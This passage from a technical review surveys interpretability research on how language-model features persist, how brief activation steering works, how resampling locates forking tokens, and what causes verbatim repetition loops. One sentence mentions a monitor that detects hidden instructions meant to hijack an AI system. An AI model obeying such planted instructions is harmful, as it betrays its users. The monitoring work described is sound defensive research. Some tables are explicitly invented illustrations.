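- The shared part comes from predictions that bypass this activation altogether, but still affect it because the network uses the same weights at every position.

In one toy task, the model received random tokens and then had to produce the tokens that had most often followed "A". When Rofin and colleagues blocked the pre-cached part, small transformers could not learn this task. Rofin and colleagues also trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and examined how it represented squares that did not affect the next move. For these squares, the pre-cached influence was positive (95% interval 0.55 to 3.05 on their scale), but the direct influence could have been zero (−4.69 to 2.74). In a pretrained language model, the features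 with extremely high or low influence on future tokens tended to concern formal material such as code.

A feature can therefore have almost no effect on the next token but an important effect many tokens later, which the one-step link measures T and D would miss. Rofin and colleagues' results are about how training produces such features, so an analyst still has to intervene on a feature to find out whether a particular answer depends on it.

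Features also differ in how long their signal lasts. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how strongly the activations point in a feature's direction some tokens after the feature was active. If m(0) is the average strength when the feature is active, m(k) the average k tokens later, and m the average over all tokens, persistence is

R(k) = [m(k) − m] / [m(0) − m]

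A value of 1 means the whole increase remains after k tokens, and 0 means none of it does. In the small open models Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, persistence fell more slowly in ordinary documents than in a control text made by joining sentences from different documents.

Luo and colleagues then built an autoencoder in which each feature has a state h that carries over from token to token:

h(t) = λ·h(t−1) + (1 − λ)·a(t)

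Here a(t) is the feature's new activity at token t, and training sets a separate λ for each feature. The state decays by half in about 7 tokens with λ = 0.9, 69 with 0.99, and 693 with 0.999, the maximum allowed. Most features were fast, but a few slow ones accumulated information about the wider context. In one application, a model monitored long texts for hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. Slow features kept the signal of such an instruction detectable over long contexts, and changing them altered the monitor's judgement.

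The persistence measurements used existing documents that the models only read, so feedback from their own output played no part. The cache isn't necessarily responsible either, because a feature for French can stay active just because new French words keep appearing. The measurements are most useful as a baseline. If a feature persists much longer in the model's own output than in human text of the same kind, a feedback loop becomes a more plausible explanation.

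### Steering that stops early

Continuous steering directly affects every forward pass. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, avoided this by steering only briefly. Their method, Prefix Steering, starts at the last prompt token and stops after a fixed number of tokens. With a length of one, it intervenes only on the activations at the last prompt token.

Zhu and Zhu tested four open models: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. Three of the five tasks concerned safe responses to harmful requests, positive sentiment and politeness. The other two required the final answer to a mathematics problem to appear inside a box command or in plain text, respectively. For the first three tasks, the steering direction was the difference between the average activations on 100 positive and 100 negative examples. For the two format tasks, it was the difference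 between activations on prompts with and without the formatting instruction. A separate language model judged whether each response showed the desired behaviour, and they also measured how much general ability the steered model kept.

Steering a single token often retained much of the control that full steering achieved, and it usually did less damage to general ability. Steering five tokens tended to give more control but do somewhat more damage. Full steering still gave stronger control in some cases. When Zhu and Zhu compared durations on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, they chose the best strength for each duration separately, so a short intervention could use a stronger push. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the same push works almost as well when applied once as when applied throughout.

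In one example, steering the last prompt token led the model to begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse a request for drug synthesis instructions. The text could easily have carried this behaviour, since a refusal naturally follows "Sorry". The results on answer formats are harder to explain this way, because the model could write up to 4,096 tokens and the format mattered only at the end, after the reasoning. The cache may have carried the effect across the reasoning, but the model might also have indicated the format early in its text.

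A mathematical result in the same work shows how the cache could do this. For a single attention unit, adding a suitable vector to one existing token can produce exactly the same output as adding another token to the prompt. This holds when everything else is fixed and the unit's weights meet a mild condition. A steered token can then act like an instruction that appears nowhere in the text. The required vector depends on the context, and the proof does not cover a whole model during free generation. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments do not distinguish between a lasting internal state and an effect that spreads through the generated tokens.

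In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering quickly creates an internal state that persists without the steering vector. They added a steering vector at an early layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one. Any new state that the layers in between had built from the vector would have remained after the subtraction. The tests used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on simple word tasks, such as changing verbs to the past tense and translating from English to Spanish.

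In all fourteen cases with a clear steering effect, the subtraction abolished the task-specific effect unless it was made late in the network. The earliest layer at which much of the effect survived ranged from 22 to 24 in Qwen and from 18 to 25 in Llama. Comparison vectors had also begun to influence the answer by those layers, so the late survival is not good evidence of a self-sustaining state. The test follows the effect only from layer to layer. A loop through text runs from token to token, and the test does not show whether the change could reach a later token through the cache or through a word that the steering had made more likely.

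Another experiment by Shih and colleagues does follow an effect across tokens. They trained a model to track a system with eight states, writing down the new state after each move. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. At a written state, they flipped this bit in the model's cached activations but left the written token unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model computed the next state from the altered activations rather than the written token 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random subspaces. In the first version, blocking a single attention connection from the edited position removed 94% of the effect.

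The edit's effect also lasted. In the second version, when the model wrote the states itself, about 86% of cases followed the altered course at each of the next three states. This does not show that the cache alone can sustain a change for that long, because once the model wrote one state that matched the edit, the text contained the change too. A behaviour can thus begin in the cache and continue through the text, though the model in this experiment was specially trained to continue from its written states.

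### A replay test with four conditions

The replay test changes the text and the cache separately. With steering as the source of the behaviour, it works as follows:

1. Generate a passage with steering on. Save both the text and the cache. This gives altered text with altered cached activations.
2. Feed that text to a fresh, unaltered copy of the model. This gives altered text with clean cached activations.
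3. Generate a passage of the same length from the same prompt without steering. This gives neutral text with clean cached activations.
4. Feed the neutral text to the model with steering on and save the cache. This gives neutral text with altered cached activations.
5. Turn steering off in all four conditions, process the last token of each passage again, and generate continuations. Score only the new text.

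Processing the last token again matters because its forward pass produces the first new probabilities. If steering were still on at that point, it would influence the continuation directly. Here are some invented results, as the share of continuations that show the behaviour:

| | Altered cache | Clean cache |
|---|---|---|
| Altered text | 80% | 70% |
| Neutral text | 15% | 5% |

Altering the text raises the rate by 65 percentage points, from 15% to 80% with the altered cache and from 5% to 70% with the clean one. Altering the cache raises the rate by 10 points, from 70% to 80% with the altered text and from 5% to 15% with the clean text, so most of the behaviour would remain if the cache were completely replaced.

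The two effects won't always be additive. Suppose the behaviour's rate is 80% with both the text and the cache altered, 20% with only one altered and 5% with neither. Altering the text then adds 60 percentage points when the cache is also altered but only 15 when it is clean, and the average of 37.5 describes neither case. This would mean the behaviour largely depends on altering both together, so the full table is more informative than the two averages.

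With 50 independent passages per condition and one continuation of each, the standard error of the cache effect in the table is about 5 points, so an effect of 10 points is hard to distinguish from chance. With 200 passages, the standard error falls to 2.6 points. Generating 200 continuations of a single passage cannot replace 200 passages, because that one passage may contain an unusually influential sentence.

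Of the two mixed conditions, clean activations with altered text are the more natural, because the model would compute exactly those activations if a user pasted the passage in. Altered activations with neutral text may never occur in practice, and a strong steering vector can push them far outside the normal range. In Shih and colleagues' experiments on word tasks, effective vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the typical difference between the model's own activations on prompts with correct examples and on prompts with scrambled ones. An effect from such a vector shows that cached activations can carry a behaviour, but does not show that they do so in ordinary use.

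A large text effect does not prove that there is a loop, because the altered passage might contain a sentence such as "I will answer in French", which works like an instruction. To establish a loop, the analyst must also find that the suspected feature becomes active when the fresh copy processes the passage, and that removing that feature makes the behaviour less common. Using another model to continue the text, as researchers have done for long reasoning, tests something else, because the second model has different features.

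Many behaviours arise without steering, so there is no altered cache to save, but an analyst can create one by changing the context. Suppose a prompt asks for rhymed answers and the model keeps rhyming for several pages. The analyst computes a cache for the prompt and answer together, then deletes the prompt's entries without renumbering the remaining positions. For comparison, the analyst computes a second cache from the answer alone, at the same positions. Both caches cover the same words, but only the first can contain information from the prompt. If the model keeps rhyming equally often with either cache, the words of the answer are enough to sustain the rhyming. If it rhymes more often with the first, the activations at those words also carry part of the instruction.

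### Finding where an outcome becomes settled

The replay test treats a passage as a whole, but a single word may have determined the outcome. Resampling can locate that word. The analyst keeps the first t tokens of an answer, generates many continuations, and calculates q(t), the share of continuations that show the behaviour. Repeating this for successive values of t shows how the outcome becomes settled.

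If the continuations use the same sampling settings as the token probabilities, q before a token equals the average of q after each possible token:

q(t) = Σ p(v) · q(t+1 | v), with the sum running over all tokens v

A single token v can therefore raise q to at most q(t)/p(v). If q is 10%, a token with a probability of 54% can raise it only to 18.5%. A jump from 10% to 85% requires a token with a probability below 12%, so sudden jumps come from unlikely tokens. A gradual rise over many tokens fits a loop that strengthens as it runs, though other causes can produce the same curve. If q is high from the start, the prompt or the model's training has probably already determined the behaviour. A rise in q alone is little evidence of a loop, because q must eventually reach 100% in any answer that ends with the behaviour.

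In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues used resampling to look for forking tokens, which are single tokens whose replacement with another likely token leads to a very different outcome. They started from one answer by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At every position, they considered up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answer from every continuation. They then tested statistically for abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers.

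They also estimated a survival rate, the chance of randomly sampling a whole answer without drawing a token that greatly changes the outcome. If h(t) is the chance of drawing such a token at position t, the survival rate is the product of 1 − h(t) over all positions. (The formula printed in the paper, one minus the product of the h(t), would give values near 1.) Even a 1% chance at each of 150 tokens gives a survival rate of only 22%.

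| Task | Answers with an abrupt change | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (mathematics, multiple choice) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K (mathematics, open answers) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (short stories) | 7% | 0.27 |

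The column on abrupt changes covers only the answer the model gave, while the survival rate also covers tokens it might have sampled instead. On CoinFlip, the given answers were stable throughout, but sampling other tokens could often have led to a different answer.

One HotpotQA question required the model to identify an American actress from her date of birth. Continuations from each of the first 33 tokens most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At the next token the model wrote "Mia", the beginning of "Mia Sara", and from then on nearly all continuations ended with that wrong answer. The model then falsely stated that Mia Sara had appeared in a particular film. A single token changed the likely answer here, but this isn't a loop because nothing repeats. Other forks occurred at tokens that look unimportant, such as an opening parenthesis.

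Bigelow and colleagues suggest that language models may decide what to write as they go, rather than plan a response. Lindsey and colleagues found a counterexample in Haiku's couplets, where the model did plan, at least over the length of a line. The findings are compatible if a model often represents several possible continuations at once, as Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit", and later tokens determine which one it writes.

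Testing every token in a long piece of reasoning takes a lot of compute, and Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested sentences instead in *Thought Anchors*. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The twenty solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that included it and 100 that started just before it, where the model wrote a new sentence in its place. From the second group, they kept only the continuations whose new sentence had a different meaning. They measured the original sentence's importance as the difference between the two groups' distributions of final answers.

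Sentences in which the model planned, expressed doubt or backtracked were the most important by this measure. When Bogdan and colleagues used a simpler method, interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer at once, sentences with calculations produced the largest changes instead. The model may need a calculation to reach the answer even if an earlier plan had already made that calculation almost certain. Someone investigating a loop should therefore let the model continue freely, because an interruption shows what the model would answer at that point but not how the text would develop.

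Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. This leaves the text in place but prevents later passes from using the cached activations at that sentence. The results agreed only loosely with resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect on fixed later text, while resampling also includes effects through the sentences in between. Blocking doesn't show whether the text or the cache carries the effect, because it cuts off the words along with anything else stored at those positions.

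Resampling also can't separate the effects of text and cache, because every continuation from a given point starts with the same text and the same cache. A jump in q shows when the outcome became settled, but not what carries it from there. The replay test can show this if the analyst ends one passage just before the jump and another just after it. Sampling 100 continuations for each of the 144 sentences in one of Bogdan and colleagues' solutions would take roughly 30 million tokens, but the analyst can find the jump without testing every position. Testing the midpoint and then repeatedly halving the remaining stretch narrows 4,000 tokens to one in twelve steps, provided that q crosses the chosen level only once. Some of Bigelow and colleagues' answers had more than one abrupt change, so it is safer to begin with a coarse scan of the whole answer.

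## Explaining verbatim repetition

A language model sometimes repeats the same sentence until it reaches its length limit. Among the behaviours that might come from a text-carried loop, this one has the best evidence, because experimenters can easily count the copies and can add or delete them. It also remains a practical problem, and *DharmaOCR* (2026), which presents small models that read text from document images, describes it as having no single cause with a direct fix. Models can also repeat an idea in new words, as they do in long reasoning, but the evidence here concerns exact copies.

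### Each copy makes the next one likelier

How often a model repeats itself depends heavily on how the program selects tokens. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages got stuck in repetition, compared with 28.94% under beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and returns the most probable. Sampling from the full distribution reduced this to 0.22%, close to the 0.28% in human text.

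The greedy passages were far more predictable than human writing. Their tokens had a geometric mean probability of 0.67, compared with 0.08 for human text. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that natural text rarely stays predictable for long because people avoid stating the obvious.

They also found that a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated, and they called this a positive feedback loop. It happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. This rise in probability is known as self-reinforcement.

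Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured it systematically. They trained a transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, gave it inputs that consisted of one sentence repeated up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of every word in every copy. With "I love oranges", for example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, and calculated three averages for each copy:

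- the probability of a word
- the share of words with a higher probability than in the first copy
- the winner rate, which is the share of words that have a higher probability than in the first copy and are also the model's top choice

After a single copy, more than 90% of the words were already more probable, even in the random strings. All three averages then rose with the number of copies and levelled off. The effect also appeared in random strings, so it doesn't depend on the sentence making sense. Probabilities rose faster and further for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so its output is especially prone to repetition.

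Even a high winner rate may not sustain a loop under greedy decoding, because the loop continues only if every word is the model's top choice. If a ten-word sentence has a winner rate of 90%, one word on average is not the top choice, and greedy decoding will produce a different word there.

Xu and colleagues wrote the repetitions themselves and gave them to an unaltered model. The model received nothing except the text, as in the clean-cache conditions of the replay test, so the text alone must be enough to raise the probabilities. However, the experiment doesn't show how often a model writes the first copy. In the Wikipedia data, only 0.02% of sentences immediately repeat the one before. They do give one example of a loop that the model entered by itself, about a lunar crater "located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", and the probability of "located" rose from copy to copy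 there too.

These results also count against an earlier theory of repetition, which approximated a language model by one whose next word depends only on the current word. In such a model, the probability of another copy would stay constant.

To counter self-reinforcement, Xu and colleagues trained the model to halve a word's probability with every repeat of the sentence. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.50% to 2.85%, and the share of duplicate four-word sequences fell from 44.20% to 22.00%. The model's predictions of ordinary text improved slightly. These results suggest that self-reinforcement causes most of the sentence loops in this model, but that much of the shorter repetition has other causes or survives the training.

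### Loops that never end

If the continuation probability is constant and below 1, a loop is certain to end at some point. With self-reinforcement, it may not. Let c(k) be the chance that the model writes another copy after the k-th repeat. The chance that the loop never ends is the product of all these values. If c(k) is 1 minus 0.5 to the power k, this gives

0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × 0.9375 × … ≈ 0.29

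so about 29% of loops go on for ever. Half of them end at the first opportunity, but a loop that survives the first few repeats will almost certainly continue.

A loop can be certain to end even if c(k), the probability that it continues after k repetitions, rises with k. It can continue forever only if the probabilities of ending, 1 − c(k), add up to a finite number. If c(k) is k/(k+1), their sum is infinite, so every loop eventually ends, although the average length is infinite.

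| Continuation probability after the k-th repeat | Still running after 10 chances to end | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (constant) | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| k/(k+1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 − 0.5^k | 29% | 29% | 29% |

The probabilities that Xu and colleagues measured level off, so in the long run their loops resemble the first row. The level they reach strongly affects how long a loop lasts under sampling. The sentence about the crater has 14 tokens, counting the full stop. If each has a probability of 0.99, the model writes the sentence again with probability 0.87 and produces about 7 more copies on average. At 0.999 per token, the average is about 71. Under greedy decoding, the loop never ends in either case.

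Some sampling methods can also make a loop endless. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, it kept repetition down to 0.36% in their test. But if self-reinforcement has raised the continuing token's probability above 0.95 at every position in the repeated phrase, the set contains only that token each time, and the loop cannot end.

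### Attention heads that copy

Each layer has several attention units, called heads. Some of them are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. In the "Aunt Sally" example, this works as follows:

1. At the first mention, attention in an early layer adds information about the preceding token, "Aunt", to the activations at "Sally".
2. When "Aunt" comes up again, the induction head attends to the position whose preceding token was also "Aunt", which is the position of "Sally".
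3. The head copies information about "Sally" to the current position and so makes "Sally" more likely as the next token.

This ability is useful in ordinary text, where names and technical terms recur. It also supports in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt.

A simplified calculation shows how such a head could produce self-reinforcement. Suppose a ten-token sentence follows 200 unrelated tokens, and the head gives a matching position 100 times as much weight as any other. With n earlier copies in the text, the matching positions receive this share of its attention:

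100n / (100n + 9n + 200)

The share of attention on matching positions is 32% with one copy, 48% with two and 78% with ten, and it approaches 92% as the number of copies grows. The larger this share, the more strongly the head promotes the next word of the sentence. The curve rises steeply and then levels off, much like the probabilities that Xu and colleagues measured. However, a real model combines many heads and need not follow this formula.

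In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) looked for induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They repeated random sequences of 50 tokens four times and ranked the model's 1,024 heads by how much each attended to earlier copies of the next token. They then took 100 texts in which the model had repeated itself under greedy decoding, and disabled heads from the point where the repetition began. Disabling the top 3% sharply reduced the number of texts that repeated. But disabling random heads also reduced it somewhat, and disabling more than the top 3% brought some of the repetition back. Induction heads seem to contribute to the loop, but disabling them also damages the model, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

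### Repetition neurons

The feed-forward networks also take part. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, studied their individual neurons in four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters, three English and one Japanese. For each model, they collected 1,000 texts that it had generated and in which the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals. They defined the onset as the point where the sequence appears for the second time, and scored each neuron by

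Δ = average activity in the 30 tokens after the onset − average activity in the 30 tokens before it

Only a few neurons had high scores. In Gemma 2B, the top four became steadily more active as the repetition went on. In all four models, the last layer contained the most high-scoring neurons, with a smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons in the middle layers detect a repeating pattern and the late ones make the model copy it.

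They then tested the neurons on 100 new repetitive texts per model. Setting the top neurons to zero from the onset reduced the number of texts that repeated by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than zeroing random neurons. In one example, Gemma was listing parts of a house and kept repeating "The driveway?". With 600 neurons set to zero, it finished the list and then wrote an ordinary paragraph about homes.

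Hiraoka and Inui estimate from this that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. But an ablation can't measure their share of the cause. Other neurons may have the same effect, in which case the true contribution is larger, and the ablation may also stop repetition only because it disturbs the text.

The opposite experiment gave weaker evidence. Raising the neurons' activity on 100 texts without repetition made many of the texts repetitive, but raising the activity of random neurons also did this, though less often. Raising 500 neurons in Gemma and 800 in Llama 3.2 3B made the models predict ordinary text very badly. Many kinds of damage can apparently make a model repeat itself, so stopping repetition is better evidence of a neuron's role than causing it.

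In one of the induced cases, Gemma was writing about kitchen sinks when the intervention began. It finished its sentence and then copied sentences from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying, since merely promoting particular words would not explain why the model returned to that earlier passage.

Doan and colleagues tested the proposed division of labour between the layers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ten labelled examples of a pattern, such as "XHXH" among random strings, and asked it to classify a new string. They then removed 250 repetition neurons at a time from the middle or the late layers, or the top 3% of induction heads. The table shows the change in recall, the share of patterned inputs that the model labelled correctly:

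| Pattern | Middle neurons removed | Late neurons removed | Induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters (XHXH) | −0.04 | −0.43 | −0.77 |
| Repeated letter (VDDD) | −0.02 | −0.56 | −0.77 |
| Mirrored letters (XBVBX) | −0.07 | −0.68 | −0.75 |
| Fruit, then animal | −0.02 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
| Vegetable, then vehicle | −0.05 | −0.59 | −0.63 |

Removing the middle neurons did less harm than it should have if they were the main detectors. It still reduced repetition in generated text, and it lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by at most about one point. Removing the late neurons cut repetition by up to 40% but lowered BLEU by as much as 12 points. So the middle neurons contribute to runaway repetition but aren't essential for recognising patterns.

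Part of the loss in the table may occur because the model outputs "no pattern" more often without the induction heads. This would also explain why it became better at labelling the random inputs, by 0.03 to 0.38.

When Doan and colleagues removed the late neurons and the induction heads together, recall on patterned inputs fell by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. They conclude that the heads detect the pattern and then activate the neurons, but the result doesn't establish that order. If the heads worked only through these neurons, removing both should do little more damage than removing the neurons alone, so the larger loss suggests that the heads and neurons work at least partly in parallel. Recording the neurons' activity with the heads disabled would be a more direct test. The positions of the components don't establish the order either. Hiraoka and Inui found induction heads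 and repetition neurons concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma 2B, but saw no strong match in Pythia 2.8B or Llama 3.2 3B.

### Repetition features

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look for the parts of a loop. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To find the layers that contributed most to repetition in inputs such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack", they compared how strongly each layer favoured "Jack" over "Jackson". They then steered the features in these layers one by one while the model answered questions, and scored each answer by a weighted share of the words that occur more than once. They classed a feature as a repetition feature if steering it produced a score of at least 0.4.

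The table gives the scores on questions that ask for lists when all of a layer's repetition features are steered up or switched off. The control column shows the effect of steering up the same number of other features.

| Model and layer | Original | Control | Steered up | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
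| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The increase in the score is partly circular, because Yao and colleagues selected the features for raising it. The decrease from switching the features off is more informative, because it played no part in the selection. It was largest on the list questions, where the original answers were most repetitive. On academic and everyday questions, the score changed by at most 0.03.

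These features may still have little to do with detecting repetition. Those that appeared in more than one set of questions mostly concerned names, times and mathematics. Under constant steering, a feature for names can fill an answer with names without any feedback, as the "hair" feature did with "hair". The score also counts any reuse of a word, so it rises even if an answer only stays on one subject.

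Yao and colleagues selected features only for their effect on the output, but a loop needs features that also respond to repetition. The features in *Qwen-Scope* and the repetition neurons affect the output and respond to repetition, so they are better candidates for forming a loop.

Checking only whether a feature is active can also lead an analyst to suspect a loop where there is none. GPT-2 small has a feature that responds most strongly to highly repetitive sequences, such as series of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves. But it is active on about 20% of tokens, and most of its weaker activity seems unrelated to repetition.

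Another GPT-2 feature fires when a pattern breaks, and it predicts further breaks. It could help explain why some loops stop for good after a single unexpected word. The break would activate the feature, the feature would make another break more likely, and the model would move away from the repeated phrase. This would be a small feedback loop through the text that works against the repetition. To test the idea, an analyst could change one word in the latest copy of the repeated phrase and measure how often the model resumes the phrase with and without the feature.

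### Two ways to start the same repetition

A model can produce the same repeated text through different circuitry. In *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), Mahaut and Franzon compared repetition that arises after natural text with repetition induced by examples. They gave Pythia models of three sizes the first 50 characters of human-written sentences and let them continue under greedy decoding. The 1.4-billion-parameter model fell into a repeating cycle in 82% of cases. From each cycle, they made a second prompt containing only the repeated sequence, written twice. The model produced the same cycle from both prompts, so any difference inside the model had to come from the context.

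After natural text, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the first cycle. With the example prompts, the probability started much lower and rose steeply once the text contained two copies. Part of this difference comes from the experimental design. The example prompts begin with the first copy, so no earlier text makes it predictable, whereas the natural prompt leads up to it.

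Mahaut and Franzon also estimated whether each attention head favoured the token that would continue the cycle or the most likely alternative. Two heads favoured the cycle in both conditions. After natural text, they became strongly active only at the second cycle, when the text contained enough copies to imitate. A third head contributed strongly only after natural text, and a fourth only with the example prompts. Many more heads each contributed a little after natural text. With the example prompts, some heads favoured the alternative, increasingly so as the cycle went on. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, repetition relied on largely the same heads in both conditions.

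These are estimates of what each head promotes, and Mahaut and Franzon didn't disable any heads to check them. Still, the timing suggests that something in the context or in the model's general preferences starts the repetition, and that copying sustains it once the context contains repeated text. Someone investigating a loop should therefore explain its start and its persistence separately.

The two conditions also differed under nucleus sampling. When the prompt contained several copies from the example condition, the model kept repeating the same phrase even at high values of p, whereas after natural text it often repeated something else. In both conditions, sampling was much less effective at stopping repetition once there were several copies, which is expected if self-reinforcement has left few alternatives in the nucleus.

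### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, give a different explanation, in which models repeat themselves because they learned to from repetition in their training data. They measured repetition as

rep-2 = 1 − (number of different word pairs) / (number of word pairs)

and sorted each of five datasets by this score into six parts of equal size. GPT-2 models trained on the more repetitive parts generated more repetitive text under greedy decoding. The models also amplified the repetition in their data, by more than ten times.

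A similar pattern appeared when Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on sets of instructions and answers. The model's output had a rep-2 of 47.79% before fine-tuning. Training on a set with little repetition (5.54%) lowered this to 15.08%, while training on a set built from Wikipedia (10.31%) raised it to 54.10%. The two sets differ in much besides repetition, so this comparison alone can't identify the cause. In Meta's OPT models, repetition fell sharply with size only up to 6.7 billion parameters, and the 66-billion-parameter model's output was still very repetitive.

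A more controlled experiment used what Li and colleagues call repetition dropout. This method randomly prevents the model from attending, during training, to word sequences that occur more than once in the text. The control blocked attention to the same number of randomly chosen words.

| Training on Wikipedia text | Rep-2 of generated text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.05% | 21.98 |
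| Random dropout | 38.33% | 23.50 |
| Repetition dropout | 9.78% | 28.26 |
| Human text, for comparison | 3.56% | |

The improvement made the model worse at predicting human text, which is what perplexity measures. Repetition in human text helps with prediction, especially of words tied to the topic. When Li and colleagues hid earlier occurrences of such words from a standard model, the model gave the next occurrence a noticeably lower probability. Hiding earlier occurrences made no difference for grammatical words or set expressions like "pair of".

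Li and colleagues regard self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning from repetitive data. They may well be right, but self-reinforcement is still a cause of repetition during generation. A model learns to copy because of its training data, and its circuits explain how it copies and why the tendency grows within a single answer. A model that can't attend to repeated sequences in training has less opportunity to learn the matching that induction heads perform. Li and colleagues didn't look for induction heads in their models, so this link between the two explanations is plausible but untested.

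Researchers disagree about how much self-reinforcement matters. When Li and colleagues applied Xu and colleagues' training method to their own model, it reduced duplicate two-word sequences (rep-2) only from 47.05% to 44.24%, and duplicate four-word sequences from 32.64% to 28.34%. Xu and colleagues had halved duplicate four-word sequences in their model. The models and test conditions differ, and neither group reports an experiment that would explain the gap.

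### How far this shows a loop between features

The only direct observation of features taking turns in a repetition comes from a small personal demonstration. *Watch a Language Model Think* shows GPT-2 small continuing "Do re mi fa sol la" with "vida de la vida de la". Four features fire in turn over three cycles, each on one token of the phrase. One of them, a feature for Spanish phrases with "la", rises in activation from 35.8 to 46.6, then falls to 43.3.

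This example illustrates well what a feature loop would look like, but it comes from one of four prompts chosen out of 18, with no reported intervention on the loop. Features tied to particular tokens will alternate in any text where those tokens alternate, including text a person wrote. Showing that the features sustain the cycle would require removing one of them and finding that the model stops repeating.

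The larger studies provide most of the evidence needed to show a feedback loop. Xu and colleagues show that repeated text raises the probability of more repetition, and Hiraoka and Inui show that it raises the activity of certain "repetition neurons". Hiraoka and Inui measured this activity on finished texts, but an unaltered model has the same activations there as during generation. Switching these neurons off during generation makes repetition less common. Together, these results are strong evidence for a loop that runs through the generated text, and reasonable evidence that repetition neurons are part of it.

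Like ordinary steering, these interventions don't separate a component's direct effects on later tokens from its effects through the generated text. None of these studies removes a component at a single step, lets the model write the next token, and then measures the same component again in an unaltered copy of the model. They also don't show which component activates which over a complete cycle. The capitals and underscores example in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model may also be a poor guide to sentence-length loops. In that example, the current token largely determines the next feature, whereas in a repeated sentence the model must use attention to compare the current position with earlier copies of the sentence.

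### Diagnosing a repeating output

An analyst with a repetitive answer can start without any interpretability tools, by varying the number of copies:

1. Keep the text before the repetition, followed by one, two, four or eight copies of the repeated phrase.
2. Feed each version to a fresh, unaltered copy of the model and multiply the token probabilities to get the chance that it writes the whole phrase again.
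3. Repeat the measurement with a different phrase of similar length and initial probability in the same place.

The results might look like these invented ones:

| Copies in the text | Self-reinforcing repetition | Repetition that the user requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Deleting all but one copy would usually end self-reinforcing repetition but not requested repetition. If the substitute phrase in step 3 shows the same rise, the model copies any repeated phrase. If only the original phrase shows it, the repetition depends on the phrase's content, perhaps because it comes from a passage the model has memorised.

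The first repeat after natural text may already be very likely, as Mahaut and Franzon found, which leaves the probability little room to rise. Further increases are easier to see in odds. A rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the odds of another copy from 19:1 to 99:1.

Under greedy decoding, a flat curve doesn't rule out a loop, because every token of the phrase may have been the top choice from the start. To test for a loop, the analyst can leave the earlier copies in place but block attention to them. If the model then stops repeating, it was using those copies. As a control, the analyst also needs to block attention to an equally long stretch of other text.

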